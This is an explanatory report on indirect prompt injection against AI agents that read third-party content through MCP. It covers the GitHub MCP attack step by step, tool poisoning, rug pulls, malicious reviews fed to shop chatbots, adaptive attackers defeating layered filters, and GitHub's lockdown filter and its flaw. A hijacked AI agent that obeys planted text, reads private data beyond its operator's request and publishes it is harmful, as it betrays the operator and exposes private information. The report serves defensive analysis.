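# Where to place defences when AI agents read content from third parties they cannot trust

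## How third-party content reaches an agent and why it can carry instructions

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by taking actions. It can search the web, query a database, edit files, run code or send email, and after each step the model chooses the next. Much of this work depends on material other people wrote, such as bug reports, web pages, support tickets, error messages and tool descriptions.

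The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and decides what it may read and do. A provider is a third party whose service, server or file supplies content to the agent. Operators rarely control what providers send, and anyone who can write into that content can try to give the agent orders. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places malicious instructions in content an agent reads while doing a task for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) gave an early account of it and demonstrated attacks on systems including Bing's GPT-4 chat. Earlier work had assumed that prompts came from the user.

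Attackers now use the technique on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A language model only produces output. To act, it needs tools, which are operations that ordinary software carries out for it. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, a developer specifies the available operations and their inputs. The model emits a structured request for one of them, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run it, and the result is added to the conversation. The model then uses the longer conversation to produce another request or an answer. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes this process as a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing it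 and updating the state, which repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

Connecting agents to services used to require custom code for each pair. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed, replaces much of that code with a common set of messages. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes three roles. The host is the application that contains the model, such as a coding assistant. It creates clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. The server offers tools and data, and it may run on the operator's own machine or across the internet. Adoption has been fast. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

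The two messages that matter most here are the client's request for a list of the server's tools and its request to run one of them. The server answers the first with each tool's name, usually a written description, and a specification of its inputs. In the project's own example of the second, the client calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters". The replies to both messages are third-party text, and both reach the model. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) points out that because the descriptions arrive first, they can steer the agent before any tool has run.

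The protocol is designed so that servers cannot read the whole conversation or see into one another. The host keeps the full history and gathers material from all its clients, so this separation does not by itself stop text from one server from influencing the requests the model sends to another.

### One reading step

Suppose an operator asks an agent to summarise the day's support tickets. The model outputs a request for the tickets, and the client passes it to the provider's server. The server looks up the tickets and returns their text as the customers wrote it. The host then adds that text to the model's context, which is the full input from which the model computes its next output. The context now contains the developer's standing instructions, the operator's request, the tool descriptions, earlier results and the tickets.

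Suppose someone writes a sentence in one ticket asking for other customers' records to be included in the reply. The model receives that sentence in the same sequence as the operator's request, and its next tool call may follow either one. The server returned what the client requested and the protocol delivered it, so this can happen without a malfunction or a break-in.

Databases once had a similar problem, and the solution shows what is missing here. Many websites used to build database commands by pasting a visitor's input into the text of the command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, into the surname field could get the database to run it. Engineers solved this with the parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a gap for the surname, and the database fixes the command's structure before the surname is inserted. The database then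 treats whatever the visitor typed only as a surname.

SQL injection has a complete cure because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that natural language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C (2025) writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". On this view, prompt injection may never have a complete cure. David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged party can get to misuse its privileges.

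Developers use special tags to separate the system's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools, and training is supposed to make the model rank these parts accordingly. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models use the tags to tell the parts apart. They trained classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical text wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then wrapped an entire ordinary conversation in the user's tags. The classifiers still gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 2% for user text. This result comes from one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the pattern recurred in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate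 (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion between parts to 70% where they measured the most.

A tag is therefore one of several cues, and an attacker controls the others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

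Training can considerably lower the odds that an attack succeeds, but how much it helps depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Each support ticket an attacker files, for example, is another attempt. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent: attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The numbers will differ for that model's successors.

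### Three kinds of untrusted provider

"Untrusted content" covers three quite different situations, and a defence that suits one can be useless in another.

In the most familiar case, an honest provider passes on text by an outside author, someone who uses its service but doesn't work for it. The Coalition for Secure AI's white paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) cites a demonstration involving the database company Supabase. Researchers showed that text in a support ticket could lead a coding assistant such as Cursor to expose private tables through an MCP server with direct database access. A stranger's public issue on the code-hosting site GitHub can carry instructions in the same way, and so can a job applicant's CV with hidden text addressed to the recruiter's screening system. The provider's code may be working as intended, so its developers have no obvious bug to fix.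 But the provider is willing to help, and it often knows which account wrote which text.

Sometimes the provider is honest but its code is flawed. In May 2025, data from different organisations became mixed because of a fault in how the work-management company Asana separated its customers. The fault affected up to 1,000 enterprises, according to the same white paper. The paper also lists AI Engine, a WordPress plugin running on more than 100,000 sites, whose MCP feature let attackers gain higher privileges. Neither fault depends on fooling a language model, and both can be fixed with a patch, a software change that removes a specific flaw but protects users only once they receive it. The plugin's developers released theirs in June 2025.

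Third, the provider itself may be malicious. It can plant instructions in a tool's description, which the white paper calls tool poisoning, or give its server a name close to that of a well-known one. It can also run a harmless server until operators have approved it and then change its behaviour, which is known as a rug pull. An attacker who takes over an honest provider's service puts the operator in much the same position. Asking such a provider to filter its output is pointless, and it will not issue a patch, so protection has to come from whoever decides which servers to admit, or from the operator.

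Malicious content can have a less obvious aim than theft. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a provider that only wants an assistant to promote its product. The provider could write only the content attached to that product, and could not see the user's data, alter the public facts or add permissions. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six language models, including GPT-5, took turns playing the user. The injected content raised the share of cases in which the user chose the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments.

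The assistant supplied the personal reasons itself, using private information that the provider never saw. The users were simulated, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. Every statement in such a recommendation can be true and every action permitted, so a filter that looks for stolen data or forbidden calls finds nothing to block. Wang and colleagues still consider it a breach, because permission to publish content about a product does not include authority to direct the user's agent.

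### When a hijacked agent can steal data

An agent that follows a stranger's instructions does only as much damage as its tools allow. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced this to a test for data theft. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, names three conditions:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
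- It has some way to send data out.

An agent that meets all three conditions can collect the data and send it to the attacker. The third condition is easier to meet than it looks, because an agent can send data out by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click. GitHub's official MCP server met all three on its own.

Vendors have usually responded to such reports by blocking the route by which data could leave, even if malicious instructions might still reach the model. This works where one company builds the whole product. But MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. An email server may then supply both the private data and the attacker's text, while an unrelated web tool provides a way to send the data out. Neither vendor is responsible for the combination. Willison concludes that vendors cannot protect people who combine tools in this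 way, and that the only safe course for those people is to avoid the combination.

The test applies only to data theft. An agent that can make payments or delete records can do harm without accessing private data, as shown by the websites Zscaler found.

### Where a defence can sit

Between the author of a text and the agent's action there are seven locations at which someone could intervene. They belong to different owners.

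| Location | What happens there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing platform | Outside authors post their text | The platform's owner, often the provider itself |
| Provider's server | Software retrieves the text and returns it | The provider |
| Registry | Operators find and install servers and skills | The registry's owner |
| Gateway | A program between agent and providers inspects, filters or blocks traffic | The operator, or a vendor the operator hires |
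| Entry to the model's context | The host adds the text to what the model reads | The host's developer, and the operator through its settings |
| Model | The model computes the next action | The company that trained it; the operator mostly just chooses which to use |
| Action | The host carries out the tool call or refuses it | The operator, through permissions and approvals that the host enforces |

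Source-side defences are protections that the provider or the publishing platform runs before content leaves it. Consumption-side defences are those that the operator runs when the agent reads the content or acts afterwards. A registry is a catalogue or marketplace of MCP servers or of skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a kind of task. Registries check a server or skill before the agent has read anything from it, and they fit neither category well.

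Gateways have become easier to build. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, covers intercepting tool calls and scanning responses. Since July 2026, MCP requests sent over the web have also carried the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can route and authorise a call without reading the message body. But the header does not include the tool's response, which a gateway must still read to catch an injection.

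The Model Context Protocol (MCP) page on tools requires servers to sanitise what their tools return. It recommends that clients validate results before the model receives them and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. The binding duty here therefore falls on the server, which belongs to the attacker if the provider is malicious.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues sorted 49 attacks by the layer of the MCP system that could stop each one earliest, and named a fallback layer in case that failed. They argue that a single line of defence is not enough because no component controls the whole system. For example, a registry can examine only what a server declares on submission. If the server turns malicious after approval, the change is visible only in the host, while the agent is running. When they compared 13 existing defences with the list, they found protection concentrated on tools, with little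 for the host, the network connection or the supply chain. They assessed whether each defence is in a position to catch an attack, but not how often it would.

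## What a defence can know and stop at each location

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack in which a stranger's bug report led a coding agent to publish its operator's private data. The security company demonstrated the attack that May on repositories it had set up for the purpose. No software malfunctioned, and parties at several of the seven locations could have intervened, so the case is useful for comparing the locations.

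### The GitHub attack step by step

GitHub keeps each project in a repository, a store of files that is either public or private. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue, such as a bug report or a suggestion, on a public repository. In the demonstration the operator had one public repository, containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. The operator used Claude Desktop, an Anthropic application running the model Claude 4 Opus, and connected it to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The attack then went as follows:

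1. The attacker opens an issue on the public repository. Its text contains instructions for any agent that reads it.
2. The operator asks the agent to have a look at the open issues.
3. The agent requests the issues, and the server returns them, including the attacker's.
4. The agent follows the attacker's text and reads the private repositories. The server allows this because the agent acts with the rights of the operator's account.
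5. The agent puts private information into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's files, and submits it to the public repository.

The proposed change leaked the data without anyone having to accept it. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, everyone can see a pull request on a public repository, and this one revealed the names of private repositories, the operator's plan to move to South America and the operator's salary.

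Claude Desktop asks by default for confirmation of each tool call, so the operator could have stopped the attack at step 4 or step 5. But Invariant Labs observed that many people choose "Always Allow" and then stop watching what the agent does. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that people tire of confirming, and that a confirmation protects only those who check every detail of the action. The details were easy to miss here because an agent dealing with issues may well need to read files and open a pull request. Only the repository name in one call and the text in another would have revealed the attack.

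Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that "GitHub alone cannot resolve this vulnerability through server-side patches". It located the problem in the agent system as a whole and said that any agent using the server was exposed, whatever its model. Invariant Labs had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sold protection for the consumption side. The same post recommends its own Guardrails, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules, and its scanner MCP-scan. Snyk (2025), a larger security company, announced a month later that it had bought Invariant Labs. DevClass judged that such tools were not a complete fix either, and Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a short commentary on the attack, admitted to not knowing the best fix.

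A blog post, flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*, rejects the label "critical vulnerability". It argues that the operator misconfigured the agent by giving it far too much access and approving its actions without reading them. GitHub had for years offered access tokens (the credentials a program uses to act for an account) that cover only chosen repositories. A token limited to the Pacman repository would have stopped the attack at step 4. Such a token helps less when someone needs public and private repositories in the same session, and Invariant Labs complained that token permissions are too rigid for this kind of work. Both sides agree that GitHub could not have fixed the problem with a patch, but they disagree about whether operators need anything new to deal with it.

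The flow remained exploitable after the 2025 demonstration. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* reported using a public issue to extract private data through GitHub's own Agentic Workflows.

### The information available at each location

The table shows what a defence at each location would have had to work with in the 2025 attack.

| Location | Who wrote the issue | What the operator asked for | Other data in the agent's reach | The pending action | What a defence there can block |
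|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing platform (GitHub's website) | Known, with the account's role in the project | Unknown | GitHub hosts the private files but cannot tell which agents will read the issue | None yet | The issue, or the account behind it |
| Provider's server (GitHub's MCP server) | Available from the platform | Unknown; only separate tool calls arrive | Whatever the operator's token opens on GitHub | Visible if the call goes to this server | The return of the issue, the private read, the pull request |
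| Registry | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None yet | Installation of the server, which was harmless |
| Gateway | Known if the response includes it | Usually unknown | Whatever has passed through the gateway | Visible if the call passes through | Any response or call on its route |
| Entry to the model's context | Known if the response includes it | Known | What the host has gathered so far, and the list of tools | None yet | The text of the issue |
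| Model | Known if the response includes it | Known | What the context contains | The model is computing it | Any action, by not requesting it, but the attacker's text feeds into the same computation |
| Action | Known if the host kept a record | Known | What the host has gathered so far | Known in full | The private read, the pull request |

No single tool call in the attack was improper. The harm came from their combination, which sent private text to a public place without the operator asking for it. GitHub could determine that the files were private and the destination was public, but it had no access to the operator's request.

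A legitimate job can send GitHub's server the same kinds of call, in the same order, as the attack. Suppose the operator wants to move some documentation from a private repository to the public one, and asks the agent to read the issues first to see what people find confusing. The agent reads the issues, reads the private files and opens a pull request containing parts of them. A server-side rule can stop the attack alone if the content itself reveals a theft, as a password would. With content such as a plan to move abroad, the rule must either stop both or let both through.

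That part of Invariant's claim is sound, but a provider such as GitHub can still prevent the attack if it accepts that it will also block some legitimate work. GitHub (2025) later added an optional filter on text from outside authors. GitHub was also better placed to stop the attack than most providers would be, because the issue, the private files and the pull request all passed through one server. Had the agent sent the data out through a separate email tool, GitHub would have received only two read requests. Invariant's suggested rule of one repository per session also blocks legitimate work, but an operator can suspend it for a job that needs two.

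The host has the best information about what the operator requested, but GitHub has better information about who wrote an issue. GitHub can check whether the issue comes from a maintainer or from an account created that morning. The host receives only what the server's response includes, and an attacker can write anything about authorship in the issue itself.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) addresses a similar placement problem in computer networks. It considers which functions a network should perform for the applications that use it. It argues that the network cannot completely perform a function that depends on knowledge only the applications at the two ends have. The applications must perform that function anyway, and the network's version is at best a partial help.

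Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The first disk may return wrong data, software on either machine may miscopy it, the network may lose or alter part of it, and either machine may crash halfway. A network that guarantees perfect transmission removes just one of these dangers. The program can deal with all of them by reading the copy back from the second disk, computing a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and comparing it with the original's checksum. If the two differ, it copies the file again. With that check in place, a more reliable network means fewer retries but does not make the result more correct.

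The paper also describes a case at M.I.T. in which people relied on a partial check. One network used a checksum to verify data on each hop between gateways, the machines that joined its parts, but not while the data sat inside a gateway. Programmers knew about the checksum and assumed transmission was reliable. Then one gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings. An operator who hears that a provider filters its content could similarly drop other precautions.

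Saltzer and colleagues still saw a role for the lower levels. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file that takes a hundred messages arrives whole only about 37% of the time, and the odds shrink exponentially as files get longer. Some effort inside the network is then well worthwhile, even if it doesn't make delivery perfect. For agents, filters at the source can similarly reduce the number of attacks that the operator's own checks must catch.

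The comparison with file transfer has limits. A checksum makes it almost certain whether two files match, but nobody has an equally decisive test of whether an action serves the operator or an attacker. Network faults are also accidental, whereas an attacker can study the check. The end-to-end argument therefore indicates where the necessary knowledge is, but a check placed there may still fail.

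It also leaves open which component counts as the end. Saltzer and colleagues call their principle a guideline and warn that identifying the end points takes care. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) applies the 1984 argument to agents and rejects the model as the end, even though the model receives both the operator's request and the third party's text: "An untrusted and manipulable agent cannot reliably block its own leaks". The paper proposes a separate program beside each agent that allows, edits or refuses every message and outside call, or asks the user for approval. This program takes its rules from a system that the agent cannot reach. The paper calls this a network defence, but it runs inside the operator's organisation and corresponds to what this report calls a gateway.

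The 1984 paper allowed for such a control. It said a network might encrypt all traffic automatically so that a misbehaving program could not deliberately send out information that should stay inside. It treated this as a separate requirement from applications' own encryption.

Fixed rules enforced outside the agent still miss a good deal. Tran and colleagues note that these rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from sending too much information to an approved one. In the GitHub attack, for example, the destination was the operator's own project. The researchers' design therefore adds a second kind of check, based on who is sending what to whom and for what task. They offer the whole design as a reference for further research.

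*APEX* (2026) puts its check where the agent acts, on the grounds that an injection has no outside effect before then. A check there cannot refuse information merely because it is untrusted, since an agent asked to summarise a web page has to use the page. The operator must first register each tool with its inputs, outputs and external effects, and the guarantee covers only actions that go through registered tools.

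Moving the check closer to the action often makes a defence harder to add to agents already in use. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compares defences by where they take effect. Those in the prompt or the model need little or no change to the agent, but they cannot control what the agent does to the operating system once malicious text has influenced it. Defences that restructure how the agent carries out tasks give stronger guarantees, but they usually require developers to rebuild part of the agent, use special tool interfaces or write policies by hand.

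### Many sources and many attempts

Filtering by sources becomes less dependable as an agent reads from more of them. Suppose an agent reads from ten sources, and each has a 0.9 probability of filtering its content reliably, independently of the others. The probability that all ten filter reliably is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Raising that to 0.9 would require a probability of about 0.99 for each source. If one of the ten is malicious, it will not filter its content, so the probability that all ten do is zero.

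This calculation assumes that the filters fail independently. If all ten sources used the same filter, they might all work or all fail together, and the figure could be as high as 0.9. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can find the weak source and write to it. Ten filters of this quality still help a lot against an attacker who picks a source at random, because on average nine of the ten work.

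The compensating advantage of filtering at the source is that one filter can protect many operators. Anthropic notes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. A mail service that removes the email protects all thousand operators, including those with no defence of their own.

A defence on the reader's side covers all ten sources but has to stop every attempt. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. The probability that the defence stops a hundred attempts in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.63. The chance of at least one success passes one half at the 69th attempt.

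Real attempts are not independent, and the success rates given earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 rose more slowly than the formula predicts. The single-attempt rate of 4.7% would imply 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the same success rates.

Differences between tasks are a likely reason. If half of an agent's tasks are impossible to hijack and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average success rate is still 1%. But the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen task is now 43%, not 63%, because repeated attempts achieve nothing on the tasks that cannot be hijacked. So the simple formula can overstate the danger from someone who keeps sending similar attacks.

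It can also understate the danger, because an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, does better as the attempts go on. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes how to automate this adjustment for direct attacks on a chat model. A second language model, which needs no access to the target's internals, writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt.

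*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) measured the difference on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, using two defences that change the prompt. Spotlighting sets trusted text apart with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the operator's request after the untrusted content. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. A failure rate of 1%, and the 0.63 calculated from it, therefore hold only while the attacks stay the same.

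### Why the miss rates of two layers do not multiply

If one defence misses 1% of attacks and a second also misses 1%, it is tempting to conclude that only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. The correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The last term equals the second layer's ordinary miss rate only if the layers fail independently. If both tend to miss the same kinds of wording, the term can be far higher. In the worst case, every attack that passes the first layer also passes the second, and the pair misses 1% of attacks, the same as each layer alone.

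Even if the layers fail independently on a test set, an adaptive attacker can succeed more often than one time in 10,000. That rate is an average over attacks that someone else selected, and an attacker who finds a text that works can send it repeatedly.

An attacker may need far fewer than 10,000 attempts to find a text that passes both layers. Suppose the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt, perhaps by practising on a copy of the same product. About a hundred attempts should produce a wording that passes the first layer. The attacker then keeps what worked and varies the rest for about another hundred attempts, until the text also passes the second. If the later changes do not undo the earlier success, the total is about 200, because the attempts needed for each layer are added rather than multiplied.

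Published tests show that an extra layer of defence can contribute little. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards stopped roughly one in twenty of the attacks that would have beaten the model, and the improved ones stopped more than four in five.

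The Fable 5.1 system card reports results for an attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without extra protection, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the scenarios. Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results for likely injections before the model acts on them, reduced the success rate to 2.05%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 18 scenarios. On a separate benchmark of previously collected attacks, single attempts against the same model succeeded 0.1% of the time.

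Anthropic calls the coding test deliberately permissive. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios, whereas real attackers rarely know the target's set-up and risk detection with each attempt. However, the test attacker had trained against earlier Claude models and ran unchanged against the new one, so an attacker that could practise on the new model and its probes together might do better.

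Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now pairs these probes by default with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The system card argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers "independently", because one examines incoming data and the other outgoing actions. The separation helps, since wording that gets past a filter on incoming text does not make publishing private files look harmless. But the same attacker writes the text and chooses which action to ask for, and can look for an action that the second layer tends to allow. Testers therefore cannot calculate the pair's miss rate by multiplying the two individual rates, and have to measure it by attacking both layers at once.

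## Filtering by the provider before content is sent

A provider's filter acts before any of the operator's defences, and the operator does not have to build it. GitHub added two such filters to its MCP server in December 2025, seven months after Invariant Labs showed that an issue posted by a stranger could expose private repositories. One removes hidden material from all text the server returns, and the other withholds text based on its author.

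### GitHub's two filters

GitHub calls the first filter content sanitisation. The source text of an issue or pull request can contain material that never appears on the web page, and a language model that receives the source text receives that material too. The server now removes three kinds of it before replying:

- Invisible Unicode characters, which take up no space on the screen but can encode a message.
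- Unsafe HTML tags and attributes. The server keeps the ones that only affect formatting.
- Undisplayed text in code blocks written in markdown, the plain notation people use to format issues.

GitHub's example is a code block that shows one harmless line on the page, but its source also contains a request for a list of the user's private repositories. Sanitisation leaves only the harmless line.

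The agent's copy of an issue is now closer to what a person would see on the website, so a maintainer who skims the issue has a chance of noticing anything strange. But the filter does not remove visible instructions, and the 2025 attack did not depend on hiding anything, since the operator gave the issues to the agent without reading them first. In the attack that Levi reported in July 2026, adding one ordinary English word to the malicious request was enough to get past the guardrails in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, and a filter for hidden text would not remove such a word.

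The second filter, lockdown mode, selects content by author, regardless of wording. When it is on, the server returns content from a public repository only if the content's author has push access, meaning the right to change the repository's files directly. Lockdown doesn't affect private repositories. Sanitisation is on by default, but the operator has to turn on lockdown by adding one header to the connection settings.

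Under lockdown, the server's response depends on the tool the agent calls. If the agent requests a single issue or pull request written by someone without push access, the server returns an error. If it requests the comments or sub-issues of an issue, or the comments and reviews on a pull request, the server removes entries by people without push access and returns the rest. An agent summarising a long discussion may therefore receive only part of it.

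Lockdown could have stopped the 2025 attack at step 3, when the server returned the attacker's issue, depending on which tool the agent used. GitHub's announcement does not name any tool for listing or searching issues, and an agent told to look at the open issues may well start with such a tool. GitHub's documentation for its agent workflows describes the coverage more broadly, as issues, pull requests, comments and discussions.

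Neither filter affects steps 4 and 5, in which the agent read the private files and published parts of them. If the same instructions had come from a web page, the agent could have carried out both steps with sanitisation and lockdown switched on. A different feature in the same release would have helped more at these steps. It lets an operator choose which of the server's tools the agent gets, though GitHub promotes it mainly as a way to save space in the model's context. If the operator had enabled only the tools for reading files and issues, the agent could not have opened a pull request through that server.

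### What lockdown costs

People make repositories public partly so that strangers can report problems. The operator in the 2025 demonstration wanted the agent to look at such reports, but lockdown would have withheld every report from an author without push access, including harmless ones. GitHub's documentation gives issue triage, the sorting of incoming reports, as an example of a workflow that an attacker might hijack and lockdown would protect. On a popular project, though, triage mostly means reading reports from outsiders, which lockdown would withhold.

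Push access is also a rough measure of trust. Someone who has reported bugs to a project reliably for ten years may not have it. The server can check which account posted a text, but not where the text came from. A maintainer might paste a user's error log into a comment, or a bot with push access might copy customers' emails into issues. Lockdown would let both through, along with any instructions they contained.

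One test suggests that lockdown can block more than GitHub describes. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports that in August a tester tried to read two issues from the public repository for the GitHub MCP server's own code, where the tester was not a collaborator. The first issue was written by someone without push access. The server returned it in full with lockdown off and gave an error with lockdown on, as intended. The second issue's author presumably did have push access, but the server blocked that issue too.

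In both cases, the server reported that it could not look up the author's permission level because the tester's access token did not allow it. Classmethod guessed that the server blocks whatever it cannot check, so lockdown works only for people reading repositories on which they collaborate. Two issues and one repository are weak evidence for a general rule, and a token with other permissions might have produced a different result. If the guess is right, the filter fails safely, but a developer who wants an agent to research someone else's library would get almost nothing from its issue tracker and would probably turn lockdown off.

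### A flaw in the trust check

A filter based on authorship needs code that determines which authors are trusted, and that code can contain ordinary bugs. GitHub's lockdown had one, now listed as CVE-2026-48529 (a CVE is a public identifier for a known software flaw). It affected servers that handled several users over the web with lockdown on. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, describes this set-up as the intended one for multi-user services such as the one GitHub runs for its Copilot assistant.

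To judge an author, the server has to look up who can see the repository and who has push access to it. It makes these queries with a user's credentials, because different users can see different things on GitHub. But the server created only one component to make these queries, using the credentials of the first user to connect, and used those credentials for every later user until someone restarted the server.

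Every later user therefore got decisions based on what the first user could see. If the first user had no access to a private repository that a colleague worked in, the server could misclassify that repository's content for the colleague. The check also relied on the current user's name, but the stored name was always the first user's. Some of these errors would only have withheld harmless text, but others could have let an outsider's text through to the model as if it were safe. If the first user's token expired or was revoked, the check failed for everyone.

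The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.0 out of 10. The flaw affected every version from 0.22.0 until GitHub fixed it in 1.1.2, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), an entry published in the US government's vulnerability database on 26 June 2026.

GitHub could fix this with a patch because the server was doing something its developers had not intended. Before the patch, operators who had switched lockdown on had good reason to believe that strangers' text was not reaching their agents, and some may have given those agents wider access as a result. The case also shows a disadvantage of filtering at the source. All of a server's users rely on the same filter, so a mistake in it can expose all of them.

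### Chatbots that read customer reviews

GitHub at least keeps track of who wrote what. Many smaller websites have the same information but discard it before the text reaches a model. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 third-party plugins that add an AI chatbot to a website, usually to answer customers' questions. It found the plugins on 10,417 websites in a snapshot from August 2024, and on 17,474 by April 2025.

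To answer questions about a shop's products, the chatbot needs the shop's text. Fifteen of the 17 plugins offer a tool that collects it automatically from the site's pages. When the researchers tried these tools on test pages, the tools mostly stripped out the HTML structure and kept all the visible text. This mixes the shop's product descriptions with reviews written by strangers. The shop's software had placed the reviews in their own part of the page, but that separation is lost when the structure is removed.

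A malicious review can stay in the chatbot's knowledge base and affect customers who ask an innocent question weeks later. The shop's owner would have trouble tracing the cause, because most of the affected plugins record the customer's question and the chatbot's answer but not the passages the chatbot retrieved.

Kaya and colleagues also checked how often strangers' text was already reaching chatbots on real sites. They randomly chose 100 online shops with a working chatbot from the most widely used plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews on their product pages. They asked those shops' chatbots about specific complaints in the reviews, and 13 of the 36 replied with details found only in the reviews.

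The paper's figure of about 13% of e-commerce sites exposed in this way comes from a sample of 100 shops using one plugin, so even for that plugin the true share could plausibly be from about 8% to 21%. The researchers think they undercounted, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. The figure measures exposure, not attacks, since the team planted nothing on live sites.

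The researchers tested the attack on a simulated shop built from a water-bottle seller's product pages. A malicious review told the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand and show the results to anyone who asked about a certain bottle. When the plugin added the retrieved text to the developer's own instructions, and those instructions were loosely worded, the attack succeeded in 41% of runs across 11 models. When the plugin put the text in the part of the conversation reserved for tool output, the rate was 13%. Seven of the plugins placed scraped text among the developer's instructions, which gave a stranger's review the same authority as the shop's instructions. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the success rates are out of date.

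The paper proposes a filter that restores the lost information. It groups the text on a page by its position in the HTML and asks a language model to look for signs of user-written content, such as usernames, dates or threads of questions and answers. The owner can then exclude those parts of the page from the chatbot's knowledge. On 30 pages from ten shops, the filter found the right parts, wrongly flagged only one, and cost about five cents a page. The trial was small, and nobody in it tried to fool the filter. But the filter only has to recognise a review, whatever the review says, which is easier than recognising an attack. As with lockdown, a chatbot without the reviews cannot tell a customer that other buyers found the lid leaky.

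The researchers warned the makers of the two most widely used plugins about the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and neither acted. The maker of the most popular plugin had acted on another report from the same team, about a flaw in eight of the plugins that let a visitor forge earlier messages in a conversation, including ones that appeared to come from the developer. It replied within three days of receiving that report in October 2024, and by December it had moved the handling of messages to its own servers. Forged messages have a standard remedy, which is to keep the record where the visitor cannot edit it. The mixing of text comes from a feature that the maker advertises, and excluding reviews would make the product a little worse for every shop that had never been attacked.

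### Sentry and the fake error report

Some providers cannot identify authors. Sentry, for example, collects error reports from other companies' software. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, code in the page sends Sentry a report for the company's developers to read. The report comes with a key called a DSN, which identifies the project and lets its holder send reports but not read them. Since the visitor's browser has to send the report, the key is in the page's code, where anyone can copy it. Sentry's documentation describes the key as safe to publish.

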